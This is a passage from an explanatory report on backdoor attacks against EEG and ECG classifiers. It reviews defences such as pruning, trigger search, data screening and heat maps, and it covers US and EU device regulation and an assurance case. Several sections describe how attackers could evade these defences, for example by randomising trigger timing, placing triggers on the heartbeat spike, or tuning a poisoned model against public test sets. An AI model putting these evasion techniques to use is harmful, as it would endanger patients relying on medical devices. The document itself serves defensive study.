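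Wang and colleagues explain that training changes a neuron's weights only if some input activates the neuron. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore barely changes neurons that activate only on the trigger.

Meng and colleagues also tried stochastic activation pruning, in which each layer of the network randomly discards 10% of its activations (the numbers that its neurons pass on). The method needs no extra data, and it lowered the attack success rate while slightly reducing clean accuracy. Larger activations are more likely to be kept, so a trigger that produces a strong response has a good chance of surviving the pruning. In both tests the attacker used the ordinary pulse and did not try to evade the defence.

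### Shapley pruning

Pruning should work better if it removes the parts of the network that the backdoor depends on. Li and colleagues tried to find those parts in *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among the players. Here the players are the network's $n$ units, and $v(S)$ is the attack success rate when only the units in the set $S$ are active. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

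$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all units. This is the same as switching the units on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the attack success rate rises when unit $i$ joins.

Suppose a network has three units. A and B can each detect the trigger alone, and C plays no part. The attack success rate is 90% if A or B is active and zero otherwise. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still detects the trigger. A defender who tested each unit by removing it alone would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The Shapley value instead averages the change from adding a unit over every order in which the units can be added. There are six orders, and A comes before B in three of them. Adding A raises the success rate by 90 points in those three and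 by nothing in the others, so its Shapley value is 45 points. B also gets 45 and C gets zero, so the defender can tell that A and B are the units to prune.

The number of sets doubles with every extra unit, so nobody can calculate Shapley values this way for thousands of neurons. Li and colleagues divided the network into four regions, which gives 16 sets, and then into 16 smaller regions, which gives 65,536. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the Shapley values of the larger and smaller regions that contain it. All the weights in a smaller region share the same Shapley values, so within that region the method removes the largest weights.

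The method then fine-tunes the network without the removed weights and calculates a cost, which is the training error plus the changes that fine-tuning causes in the attack success rate and clean accuracy. If the cost is above a threshold, the method prunes more weights and tries again. Taken literally, this formula is odd, because it penalises a rise in clean accuracy as much as a fall, and it measures only the change in the attack success rate, not whether the rate is low.

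Li and colleagues tested the method on three motor imagery datasets and four networks, with the pulse as the trigger. These are the results, averaged here over the 12 combinations:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 52.3% | 55.7% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 67.9% | 37.2% |
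| Gradient-based pruning | 69.4% | 37.0% |
| Shapley pruning | 81.1% | 7.2% |

Shapley pruning did far better than the alternatives, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Fine-pruning left the networks with an accuracy of 52%, which is little better than chance in a two-class task. A network that classifies at random will put about half of all trials in the target class, with or without a trigger. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points here but raised it in tests by Meng and colleagues. Stochastic activation pruning lowered it by 30 points here but only slightly in their tests. The competing defences may have been badly tuned.

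The averages also hide some large drops in accuracy. On one dataset, Shapley pruning cut the attack success rate against ShallowConvNet, a small convolutional network, from 95.0% to 5.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.3% to 68.5%. If the trigger no longer had any effect, the pruned network wrongly chose the target class in only about 5% of trials from other classes. With two equally common classes, its clean accuracy then implies that it missed about 58% of trials from the target class. Pruning may have removed much of the network's ability to recognise that class along with the backdoor, and a user would find that one of their imagined movements often did nothing.

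The method was less effective when more of the training data was poisoned. These are the attack success rates before and after pruning for EEGNet:

| Attack | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow period pulse | 80.0% → 10.0% | 97.9% → 19.0% |
| BadNets, a fixed patch borrowed from image attacks | 72.6% → 9.5% | 96.1% → 29.5% |
| Spatialspectral-Backdoor | 86.0% → 10.3% | 99.3% → 25.7% |

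The exact figures warrant some caution because Li and colleagues report the same attack success rate after pruning, 6.89%, in two tests of the pulse attack on EEGNet. Before pruning, the rate was 91.7% in their main comparison and 74.5% in a later test with 10% poisoning.

A bigger problem is that the defender needs recordings that contain the trigger, because calculating the Shapley values requires measuring the attack success rate. A developer who has downloaded a poisoned dataset doesn't know what the trigger is or which class it targets. With that information, the developer could try something simpler, such as adding the trigger to clean trials and training the model on them with their correct labels.

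Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could try to make the backdoor depend on weights that the network also needs for its normal task, so that removing them would ruin the network's performance on that task.

### An attack built to survive pruning

Wang and colleagues did something close to this in their attack on ECG classifiers, which hides the backdoor in neurons that a defender can't remove without losing accuracy. They compared the full attack with versions that lacked the preparation for a particular defence. These are the attack success rates for the network that read pictures of the ECG trace:

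| Defence in place | Data | Full attack | Without preparation for that defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning and fine-tuning | original | 93.3% | 38.2% |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | "external" | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| Autoencoder that screens inputs | original | 93.3% | 45.4% |
| Autoencoder that screens inputs | "external" | 97.5% | 33.8% |

With no defence, the full attack succeeded 94.7% of the time on the original data, so the defences appear to have reduced its success rate by less than two percentage points. However, the figures for the full attack are identical under both defences. Wang and colleagues may have measured them once and reused them, in which case it is unclear which defences were active.

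To bring the attack success rate on ECGs down to 40%, the defender had to keep pruning neurons until clean accuracy fell below 40%. A basic version of the attack on photographs of faces was much easier to remove, with its success rate falling to 10% with a 5% loss of accuracy.

These results are the clearest evidence that a defence for heart or brain signals that appears to work against an unprepared attacker can fail against one who has prepared for it. They don't show whether Shapley pruning would also fail. Shapley pruning measures each neuron's effect on the attack rather than its activity on clean data, so it wouldn't overlook the neurons that Wang and colleagues chose. But it would still have to remove neurons that the network needs, and nobody appears to have measured how much that would reduce accuracy.

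### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender who has only the model can try to reconstruct the trigger. *DeBUGCN* (2025) explains that Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as the possible target. It looks for a class that the model will assign to inputs after a much smaller change than the other classes need. This method failed against Professor X.

The usual test for "much smaller" can't work with two classes. It takes the distance of each class's value from the median, divides it by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and flags results above 2. With two values, the median is halfway between them, so both distances are equal and the result is always $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$. So the test could never flag a backdoor in a P300 classifier, an error detector or a two-class motor imagery model, however obvious it was. The developer would have to compare the alterations with those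 for a clean model instead.

The size of the trigger is another difficulty, as it was with Professor X. Even at low voltage, a pulse train that runs through the whole trial in every channel is too spread out to count as a small trigger. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that a related method, TABOR, even relies on the trigger being a geometric shape or symbol in the corner of an image.

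A more direct search might work better for EEG. An outside attacker needs a simple, repeatable waveform, so a developer could add many different pulses, sine waves and sawtooths to clean trials and check whether any of them makes the model assign most trials to one class. The search wouldn't have to find the exact trigger, because Meng and colleagues' models also responded to pulses with different periods and duty cycles from those used in training. The developer would need to test the same waveforms on a clean model, since strong pulses can affect its output too.

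An attacker who expected this search could add correctly labeled recordings with slightly different pulses to the poisoned data, which would train the model not to respond to those pulses. But a model that responds only to the exact pulse is harder to attack in practice, where movement and distance distort the signal. The search would also miss spatial filters and other triggers that depend on the patient's own EEG.

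### Screening the training data

Software can search for something that a person reading the traces would miss, namely a pattern that repeats across many recordings.

Averaging recordings could reveal a trigger like the cosine wave that Chang and colleagues added to ECGs, which has a fixed amplitude and length. Suppose the wave is 25 microvolts high and always starts at the same point in a recording, and the ECG has a standard deviation of 150 microvolts. Heartbeats in different recordings aren't synchronised, so averaging 430 poisoned recordings would reduce the ECG's standard deviation to about $150/\sqrt{430} \approx 7$ microvolts while leaving the wave at 25. The developer wouldn't know which recordings were poisoned, but could average those for each label and from each contributor separately. An attacker could defeat simple averaging by starting the wave at a random point in each recording.

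Averaging frequency spectra avoids that problem, because a spectrum's strength doesn't depend on when the pattern starts, but detecting small EEG triggers this way takes a lot of data. By the earlier estimate, the 1% pulse in the P300 data was really about 17% of the filtered signal's standard deviation. In a rough calculation that again treats the EEG as noise spread evenly from 1 to 40 Hz, the pulse adds only about 2% to the power at 10 Hz, while the power at any one frequency in a one-second trial varies by about 100%. Averaging all 363 poisoned trials in one channel reduces this variation to about 5%, which is still larger than the pulse's effect. Combining 32 channels would reduce it to about 1% if they were independent, but real EEG channels aren't. A screening program would have to combine evidence from several frequencies and channels, and mixing poisoned trials with clean ones would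 make detection harder.

Other methods use the network's response to each sample. In experiments on their own attack, Dong and colleagues found that samples with the trigger produced unusually strong responses in the network's later layers. Their defence ranks samples by this response, treats the top few per cent as poisoned, and trains the model to unlearn them. When 10% of the samples were poisoned, isolating the top 5% was enough. The method doesn't require training a model from scratch, but the defender must have a set of samples that includes some with the trigger, which a hospital that buys a finished model usually wouldn't have.

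*TimeGuard* names E2ABL as a representative defence for time-series classifiers. According to *BadTime*, E2ABL gives the network an extra output that detects suspected backdoor samples and corrects their labels, and it works particularly well against triggers in the frequency spectrum. Correcting labels wouldn't help against a clean-label attack such as Professor X, because its labels are already correct.

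Attackers can also adapt to data screening. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* reports that two image attacks, Adaptive Blend and Wasserstein Backdoor, get past defences that examine the poisoned training set because the attacks were optimised for stealth. Professor X evaded Spectral Signature, a defence of this type, without being optimised against it.

### Checking the live signal

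A device could also check each piece of signal before classifying it. In *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025) trained networks to recognise tampered ECGs. They recorded 54 people during seven everyday activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, and cut the recordings into four-second pieces. To create tampered pieces, they replaced parts of one person's ECG with parts of another's from the same activity and smoothed the joins.

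The best network, which combined convolutional layers with a transformer, detected tampering with an average accuracy of 99.45%. Its accuracy was 99.9% when ten short fragments replaced half of the piece and 98.5% when a single block replaced half. A plain convolutional network averaged 99.16% and needed about a fifteenth of the computation, which matters for a wearable device, but its results varied more between training runs.

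The networks did slightly better when there were more joins, which suggests that they were detecting the points where one person's heartbeat changes to another's. A backdoor trigger creates no such point, because it is a small waveform added to the patient's own ECG, which continues unchanged underneath. Deshpande and colleagues also propose an identity check for pieces that come entirely from another person, but an ECG with a trigger would probably pass that too, because the heartbeat is still the patient's.

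The detectors also had an easier task than they would face in practice. They were trained on the same types of tampering they were tested on, and half of the pieces had been tampered with, whereas in real use almost all would be genuine. The best network's figures imply that it flagged about 0.5% of the genuine pieces. The pieces overlap, so a new one starts every 2.8 seconds, or about 31,000 times a day. A monitor worn all day would raise around 150 false alarms. Deshpande and colleagues used fixed tampering patterns and didn't test an attacker who could adjust them to fool the detector.

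Autoencoder screening is closer to what a backdoor defence needs, because it checks for anything unusual and doesn't depend on knowing the type of tampering in advance. However, Wang and colleagues' prepared attack evaded it, and it works less well on EEG than on ECG because normal EEG is much more variable.

Hardware can help defend against triggers sent by radio. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* recommends shielding and sensors that stop a device when they detect abnormal electromagnetic conditions. It proposes these defenses against pulses that make chips malfunction, but they should also make it harder to inject a trigger. However, an attacker can easily disable a device that stops whenever it detects interference, and disabling an implanted defibrillator could be as dangerous as the backdoor.

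### Could a heat map reveal the trigger?

Attribution methods estimate how much each point of an input contributed to a model's output, and usually show the result as a heat map over the signal. If a trigger caused an ECG model to classify a recording as "normal", the map should in principle highlight the trigger rather than the heartbeat.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, compared 12 attribution methods on ECG classifiers. They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights. The networks were all accurate, but the heat maps were much less dependable:

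- *Agreement between methods:* correlations between maps from different families of methods were uniformly low, even for the same network and the same ECG.
- *Agreement between networks:* for most methods, maps from equally accurate networks had an average correlation of 0.41 to 0.65.
- *Dependence on the network:* after the researchers had replaced all the learned weights with random ones, three methods (Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation) still produced maps that partly resembled the originals.
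- *Finding what matters:* the researchers altered the 30% of each ECG that the map marked as most important. With SmoothGrad's maps, this reduced the networks to guessing, with a score of about 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With GradCAM's maps, the score only fell to 0.92, so GradCAM had missed most of what the networks were using.

SmoothGrad was the best at finding the important parts of the signal, but its maps didn't depend entirely on what the network had learned.

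*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports more favourable results for GradCAM and another method, integrated gradients. Removing the 20% of features they ranked most important cut the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for randomly chosen features. The maps also lost their structure when the researchers randomised the model's weights. The two studies used different networks and data, so a method that works on one ECG model may fail on another, and a developer would have to test it on the model in question.

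Neither study involved a backdoor, and finding a trigger may be easier than explaining a diagnosis. A trigger is a single, strong cause, and researchers who planted one would know where it was, so they could check whether the map highlights it. Arends and colleagues' setup would need changes for this test because it used median beats, and combining beats weakens any trigger that isn't synchronised with the heartbeat.

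In the second study, only 4.7% of the importance fell on the flat stretches between the waves of the heartbeat. A recording in which those stretches received most of the importance would be worth inspecting. An attacker who expected this check could place the trigger on the tall spike of the heartbeat, where the map normally shows the most importance.

The main limitation of a heat map is that it explains only one output for one input. The backdoor is inactive on clean recordings, so their maps would look normal no matter how good the method was. Heat maps could help investigators examine a suspicious recording after an incident if the device had stored the exact signal its classifier received.

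## What backdoors mean for the approval and monitoring of medical devices

No published defence reliably finds every backdoor in an EEG or ECG model, so manufacturers and regulators have to decide how much effort the threat deserves. That depends on who could carry out an attack, what they would gain, and whether they have an easier way to do the same harm.

### Who could attack, and what they would gain

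Chang and colleagues sort the possible attackers on healthcare AI by identity and access. The table applies their scheme to the two kinds of access that a backdoor in an EEG or ECG device needs, and adds dataset suppliers:

| Attacker | Influence on training | Influence on the signal | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | own recordings, if the developer uses them | own electrodes or home monitor | hiding a condition, or appearing sicker |
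| Clinician or technician | recordings and labels they contribute | equipment and files at work | payment for unnecessary treatment |
| Developer or cloud provider | up to complete control | recordings that customers upload | sabotage, extortion |
| Dataset supplier | the data they supply | usually none | sabotage, selling the trigger |
| Insurer | little | little | lower costs |
| Criminal group | through a break-in | through a break-in | ransom |

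Only developers and some hospital staff have both kinds of access through their ordinary work. Chang and colleagues note that researchers usually assume cloud providers might pry into patients' data but won't sabotage the model. A criminal group has neither kind of access at first, but may gain both by breaking into a hospital that still runs old software such as Windows XP. Insurers may have the most money at stake, but they have little access.

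*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) focuses on insiders who contribute training data as part of their job, such as radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators. For ECG, the equivalents would be the technicians who record the traces and the staff who label them for research. These insiders need no special computer privileges. They might want to harm patients, damage a rival hospital or make money.

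No backdoor attack on a medical device appears to be publicly known. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attack scenarios, from pneumonia detection to organ allocation, and state that none is a documented incident. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a triggered error looks like any other mistake by the classifier and a hospital would have little reason to investigate it.

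### Is the threat urgent?

Meng and colleagues describe their pulse attack as a critical security concern that needs urgent attention. One argument for urgency is that a poisoned dataset or pretrained model can end up in many products. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that a single compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. That range is their own projection, but supply-chain attacks have happened. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders tampered with a software company's product before the company sent it to thousands of organisations.

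The main argument against urgency is that most people with the necessary access have simpler ways to do harm. Someone close enough to inject a signal into a wheelchair's electrodes could also damage the wheelchair. A hospital employee who can edit stored ECGs could replace a patient's recording with a healthy person's. A patient who wants to hide atrial fibrillation could ask a friend to wear the monitor for a day. None of these people has to poison a dataset years in advance and hope that a manufacturer trains on it, gets the product approved and doesn't remove the backdoor by retraining.

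This argument is convincing for attacks on one patient by someone nearby, but weaker for a supplier who could plant the same backdoor in many products and use it later or sell it. A backdoor is also easier to deny, because a swapped recording or a cut cable is evidence of tampering, while misclassified heartbeats are common. The threat therefore seems to justify precautions that cost little or are useful for other reasons, but not yet ones that would keep helpful devices from patients.

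### How many poisoned samples are enough?

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, usually with an attack success rate of at least 60%. They also concluded that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. In one of their examples, an institution contributes 20,000 samples to a shared dataset of a million. If 250 of the institution's samples are poisoned, the poisoned samples make up only 0.025% of the dataset.

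The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The paper's summary gives each experiment a clinical application, but most of the experiments used ordinary text, general image collections or simulations. The paper covers language models, image models and reinforcement learning agents, but not EEG or ECG classifiers.

Abtahi and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. They reason that three to five training passes give a model 750 to 1,250 exposures to 250 poisoned samples, which is enough to learn the trigger however much clean data there is. But training repeats the clean samples three to five times too, so repetition alone can't explain why more clean data wouldn't weaken the backdoor. In Seddik and Seddik's small mathematical model, the backdoor's strength depends on the share of training data that is poisoned.

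The ECG results don't show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number or the share of poisoned recordings, because both rose together in Chang and colleagues' experiment. A better test would keep the number of poisoned ECGs at 250 while increasing the clean recordings from, say, 5,000 to 500,000. Until someone does this, developers shouldn't count on a large dataset for protection.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

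Before approval, a manufacturer tests the classifier on recordings with known labels. Suppose that the model has a backdoor and that something resembling its trigger occurs by chance in one of every 10,000 recordings. The probability that a test of 1,000 recordings includes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Even then, the test would probably contain only one such recording. The backdoor would cause at most one error, and none if the recording already belonged to the target class. A classifier with 85% accuracy makes about 150 other errors in the same test, so nobody would have a reason to examine this one in particular.

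A larger test doesn't help much. It would need about 30,000 recordings to have a 95% chance of including the pattern at least once. A test of that size would contain about three recordings with the pattern, alongside some 4,500 ordinary errors.

Overall accuracy is also too insensitive to reveal a backdoor reliably. With 1,000 recordings, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. The two-point loss of clean accuracy in Chang and colleagues' attack would be within that margin. If a backdoor only made the model misclassify one in 10,000 recordings, accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a margin of error that small would require about 49 million recordings.

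An accuracy test fails to find a backdoor because its recordings almost never contain the trigger, not because it has too few recordings. If the testers knew the trigger, they could find the backdoor by adding the trigger to just ten recordings, since a backdoor with a 90% attack success rate would change the label on about nine of them.

Some triggers occur in ordinary test data. The insiders in Abtahi and colleagues' analysis can add training samples but can't alter the signals that the finished model receives, so the trigger has to be something that patients already have. In their radiology scenario, it is membership of a demographic group, and the model misses pneumonia in that group. A similar attack on ECG models is conceivable, because neural networks can estimate a person's age and sex from an ECG.

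An attacker whose trigger occurs naturally in one patient group's recordings needs access only once, but is easier to catch. If the group makes up 5% of a 1,000-recording test, 50 recordings carry the trigger, and scoring that group separately could reveal the problem. The test also needs enough sick patients from each group. If only a tenth of those 50 patients have the arrhythmia, the only evidence would be five missed diagnoses. Developers already test by subgroup to check for bias, and this also helps defend against backdoors with common triggers. It misses rare triggers, but an attacker who uses one must also get it into the recordings of the targeted patients.

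### What US rules require

Most ECG software reaches the US market through a process called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks, it must also satisfy section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section requires the manufacturer to:

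- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates and patches;
- list the device's software components, whether commercial, open-source or off-the-shelf.

Congress added section 524B at the end of 2022. The FDA interprets "the ability to connect" broadly, so a USB port or Bluetooth may be enough to bring a device under the law.

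The "reasonable assurance" requirement is broad enough to include protection against backdoors, but it doesn't mention them or prescribe a test. The component list would show that a product contains a particular software library, which helps when someone finds a flaw in that library, but it doesn't have to describe the training data. It is unclear whether downloaded model parameters count as a software component, and even if they do, their name and version don't reveal whether they are poisoned.

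The FDA's guidance on premarket cybersecurity, finalized in 2023 and updated since, explains how to meet these duties. It recommends a threat model (a systematic account of how someone could attack the device), a security risk assessment and tests that include attempts to break in. The threat model is the natural place to consider a poisoned dataset. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can meet the law in another way.

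The guidance most relevant to backdoors, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft labeled "Not for implementation". It covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, and its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning as a threat. It also includes an example model card, a short public description of a model, which could tell buyers where the training data came from.

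FDA has been slow to issue the final version. The device centre's plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, put it on the lower-priority "B-list". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

The rules for updates are more developed. Each retraining of an AI model could once have required a new submission. Manufacturers can now ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an authorised plan doesn't need a new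 marketing application for each change the plan covers.

This helps patients get better models sooner, but every retraining on new data gives an attacker another chance to insert a backdoor. If the plan requires only accuracy tests, a poisoned update could pass them all and reach patients without a new FDA review. The plan is therefore a good place to include tests for backdoors.

The FDA is also considering new ways to evaluate generative AI, which produces text or images, and published a discussion paper on this in August (FDA, 2026). According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output and watching for declining performance.

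These are ideas for comment, not requirements, and an ordinary ECG classifier isn't a generative model. The exchange would also be a poor one for backdoors, because monitoring can reveal a gradual decline from evidence that accumulates in normal use, but a backdoor leaves no evidence until an attacker uses it. However, the paper does describe a problem that ECG developers share: manufacturers can see little of how other companies built the foundation models they use.

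Abtahi and colleagues argue that FDA policy concentrates on declining performance and neglects deliberate attacks. US law does not specifically require manufacturers to test for poisoning, so the criticism is fair on that point. It is less fair about security in general, because section 524B makes manufacturers responsible for protecting their devices against deliberate attacks.

### What EU rules require

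The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to manage information-security risks and protect devices against unauthorised access, but doesn't mention data poisoning. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including manipulation of the training data (data poisoning), manipulation of pretrained components (model poisoning) and inputs designed to make the model fail.

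Article 15(5) of the AI Act is the closest that either jurisdiction comes to a legal duty to guard against backdoors. Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices, and Article 15(5) does not prescribe a test. Its phrase "where appropriate" also leaves the manufacturer some discretion. But a manufacturer that had never considered poisoning would struggle to show that it had complied.

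An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale, to assess it. The MDR requires this for most diagnostic software, so an ECG arrhythmia classifier should qualify. A brain-controlled wheelchair may not, because powered wheelchairs are usually in the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers assess their own products. Unless the BCI moves it into a higher class, the wheelchair could be exempt from the duty on high-risk devices even though it acts without human review, while the duty would still apply to ECG software whose results a cardiologist checks.

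The AI Act lets manufacturers combine its paperwork and tests with those of the MDR, so one notified body can assess compliance with both laws. The Act also lets manufacturers make changes they specified at the first assessment without being assessed again, much as the US change control plan does.

These duties were due to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. A device already on sale by then is exempt until its manufacturer makes a significant design change. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. If lawmakers adopted this change, protection against poisoning would depend on the MDR and any rules added to it.

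Another EU law, the European Health Data Space, could affect where training data comes from, because it will make health records from 27 countries more available for research. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Abtahi and colleagues want these to include security checks, because they fear that three to five compromised countries could poison a model trained across all 27. In Chang and colleagues' simulation of hospitals training a model together, the attack worked more than half the time only when the malicious hospitals poisoned 40% of their data. A few malicious participants could therefore do damage, but they might need to poison more than a few hundred samples.

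### What the standard tests would reveal

Manufacturers often support an application with tests from published technical standards. Two of these standards are relevant to ECG triggers, one for the electronics and one for the algorithm.

IEC 60601-1-2 covers electromagnetic interference. A laboratory exposes the running device to static discharges, power supply disturbances and radio waves. The device passes if it stays safe and keeps performing the functions its manufacturer has defined as essential.

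In the general radio test, the field is 3 volts per metre for hospital equipment and 10 for home equipment, and its strength rises and falls 1,000 times a second. An amplifier that responds to this variation produces a 1,000 Hz signal, far above the frequencies that EEG and ECG filters keep. A device could therefore pass the test easily and still be vulnerable to a radio wave whose strength varies at the frequency of a brain wave or heartbeat.

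A second test imitates phones and two-way radios held close to the device, with fields of up to 28 volts per metre. Some of these transmissions switch on and off 18 times a second, which makes this test more useful because both EEG and ECG devices record signals at 18 Hz. If an 18 Hz pattern appears in the recording, an attacker could probably inject other slow patterns too. The standard also lets manufacturers test other rates if their risk analysis shows a need for them, so they could add the five or ten pulses a second that Meng and colleagues used.

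Even so, the test would probably not expose the backdoor itself. The engineer would have to use a pattern close enough to the trigger, and the simulated patient would need a heart rhythm for which the backdoor changes the model's answer. If the simulator produced a normal heartbeat, for example, a backdoor that makes the model answer "normal" would have no visible effect.

Cloud software such as DeepRhythmAI has no electrodes or amplifier. Its maker tests the classifier on stored recordings, and the company that makes the recorder tests the electronics without the classifier. Neither has to check whether a pattern injected at the electrodes changes the diagnosis.

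ANSI/AAMI EC57 is the standard for testing algorithms that detect heartbeats and arrhythmias. The manufacturer runs the algorithm on public databases and reports how many of the labelled events the algorithm finds and how many of its detections are correct. The standard uses 44 recordings from one of these databases, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, and they are apparently the same ones that Wang and colleagues used.

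Such a test makes products easier to compare and exposes weak algorithms, but it is poorly suited to finding backdoors. The recordings are public, so before releasing a poisoned model, an attacker can make sure that it scores well on them and that none of them contains the trigger. If the trigger occurred by chance in one of every 10,000 recordings, the probability that a set of 44 would contain it is 0.4%. The standard also uses recordings with added noise, but the noise imitates muscle activity, moving electrodes and slow drifts, not regular pulses. The test also bypasses the electrodes, because the files go straight into the algorithm.

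There seems to be no equally established public test for BCI classifiers. A manufacturer would have to design its own and convince the regulator that it is adequate.

### An assurance case for an ECG classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Suppose a developer builds a handheld ECG monitor that detects atrial fibrillation by fine-tuning a public pretrained model on 50,000 recordings, 10,000 from each of five hospitals. The assurance case must support the claim that nobody can make the monitor miss atrial fibrillation by adding a hidden pattern to the signal.

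**Data provenance.** The developer records which hospital, device and person each ECG came from, who labelled it, and a checksum made at the time of recording. The developer can then search for unusual contributions, such as a technician whose recordings nearly all carry the same label. If one hospital supplied 250 poisoned recordings, they would be 0.5% of all the data but 2.5% of that hospital's, so checking each hospital's data separately would make them easier to spot.

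Privacy law makes it harder to run checks across different hospitals' records. Abtahi and colleagues point out that many hospitals avoid analysing identifiable records together for fear of breaking the rules, which they describe as a practical obstacle rather than a legal prohibition. The developer could reduce the problem by having each hospital run the checks on its own records and share only the results.

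The developer can also train five extra models, each without one hospital's data. If a hospital poisoned its recordings, the model trained without them shouldn't respond to the trigger. All five would still inherit any backdoor in the pretrained model, so a sixth should start from random parameters. Abtahi and colleagues propose a similar check on a larger scale, running several different models and investigating where they disagree. They acknowledge that nobody has validated their system in clinical use.

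**Signed checkpoints.** A digital signature on the pretrained model shows who published it and that nobody has altered the file since. It would protect against someone replacing the file on a download site, but it can't show that the publisher trained the model on clean data. The developer should also sign its finished model, and the monitor should refuse to run any other. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* recommends giving each device a unique digital credential during manufacture, so that a hospital's system can recognise a counterfeit. It also recommends tamper-evident packaging and supplier audits.

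The test recordings should come from hospitals that supplied no training data. This gives a fairer estimate of accuracy. It also prevents an attacker who supplied training data from adding triggered recordings with false labels to the test data, which would make the test count the backdoor's answers as correct. The developer should keep the test recordings private so that an attacker can't check the poisoned model against them.

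**Trigger probes through real leads.** The tests described so far would include the trigger only by chance, so the developer also has to search for it. The waveform search suggested earlier for EEG works here too, run on recordings of atrial fibrillation with the sixth model for comparison. This search covers the case where an attacker edits stored files.

The developer then feeds simulated heart rhythms and the most suspicious waveforms into the monitor's contacts to find out which waveforms get through the amplifier and filters. Testing 20 waveforms at three amplitudes, with 100 recordings of 30 seconds for each combination, takes 50 hours. If a waveform at a given amplitude changes none of the 100 labels, the developer can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than 3% of labels in general.

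That result applies only to the waveforms the developer tried. The probes could miss an unusual trigger, but they should catch simple ones like those used in most of the ECG and EEG experiments.

A developer that retrains its model twice a year for five years gives attackers ten more opportunities to insert a backdoor. Each new version should go through the same backdoor tests as the first, and the developer should examine the recordings for which the old and new versions give different outputs. Writing these steps into the change control plan would commit the developer to them before there is commercial pressure to release an update.

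**Field monitoring.** Suppose the monitors produce 100,000 recordings a year and an attacker adds the trigger to 20 of them. If cardiologists check a random 1% of recordings, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that poisoning typically takes 6 to 12 months to detect and can take years.

Running a second model on every recording would help, but the two models might disagree on 10% of them, or 10,000 a year. The cardiologists would do better to start with recordings that one model confidently labels normal and the other confidently labels atrial fibrillation. Several such cases from one clinic or device would be worth investigating.

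An investigation requires the exact signal that the classifier received, so the developer has to store it, which puts patients' privacy at risk. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* cites research in which newer machine-learning methods identified people from supposedly anonymous ECGs, and advises companies to limit what they keep and for how long. The developer could keep every signal for a few months, then only the recordings on which the models disagreed.

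The table shows how much of this assurance case the law requires. The AI Act duties apply from August 2028.

| Step | United States | European Union | Not required by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | draft guidance recommends describing the data | AI Act requires records of the data's origin | comparing models trained without each hospital |
| Signed checkpoints | law requires secure processes; guidance recommends signed updates | AI Act requires measures against model poisoning, where appropriate | signing the pretrained model |
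| Independent test data | draft guidance recommends it | AI Act requires data for an independent evaluation | keeping the test recordings private |
| Trigger probes | no specific requirement | no specific requirement | the whole step |
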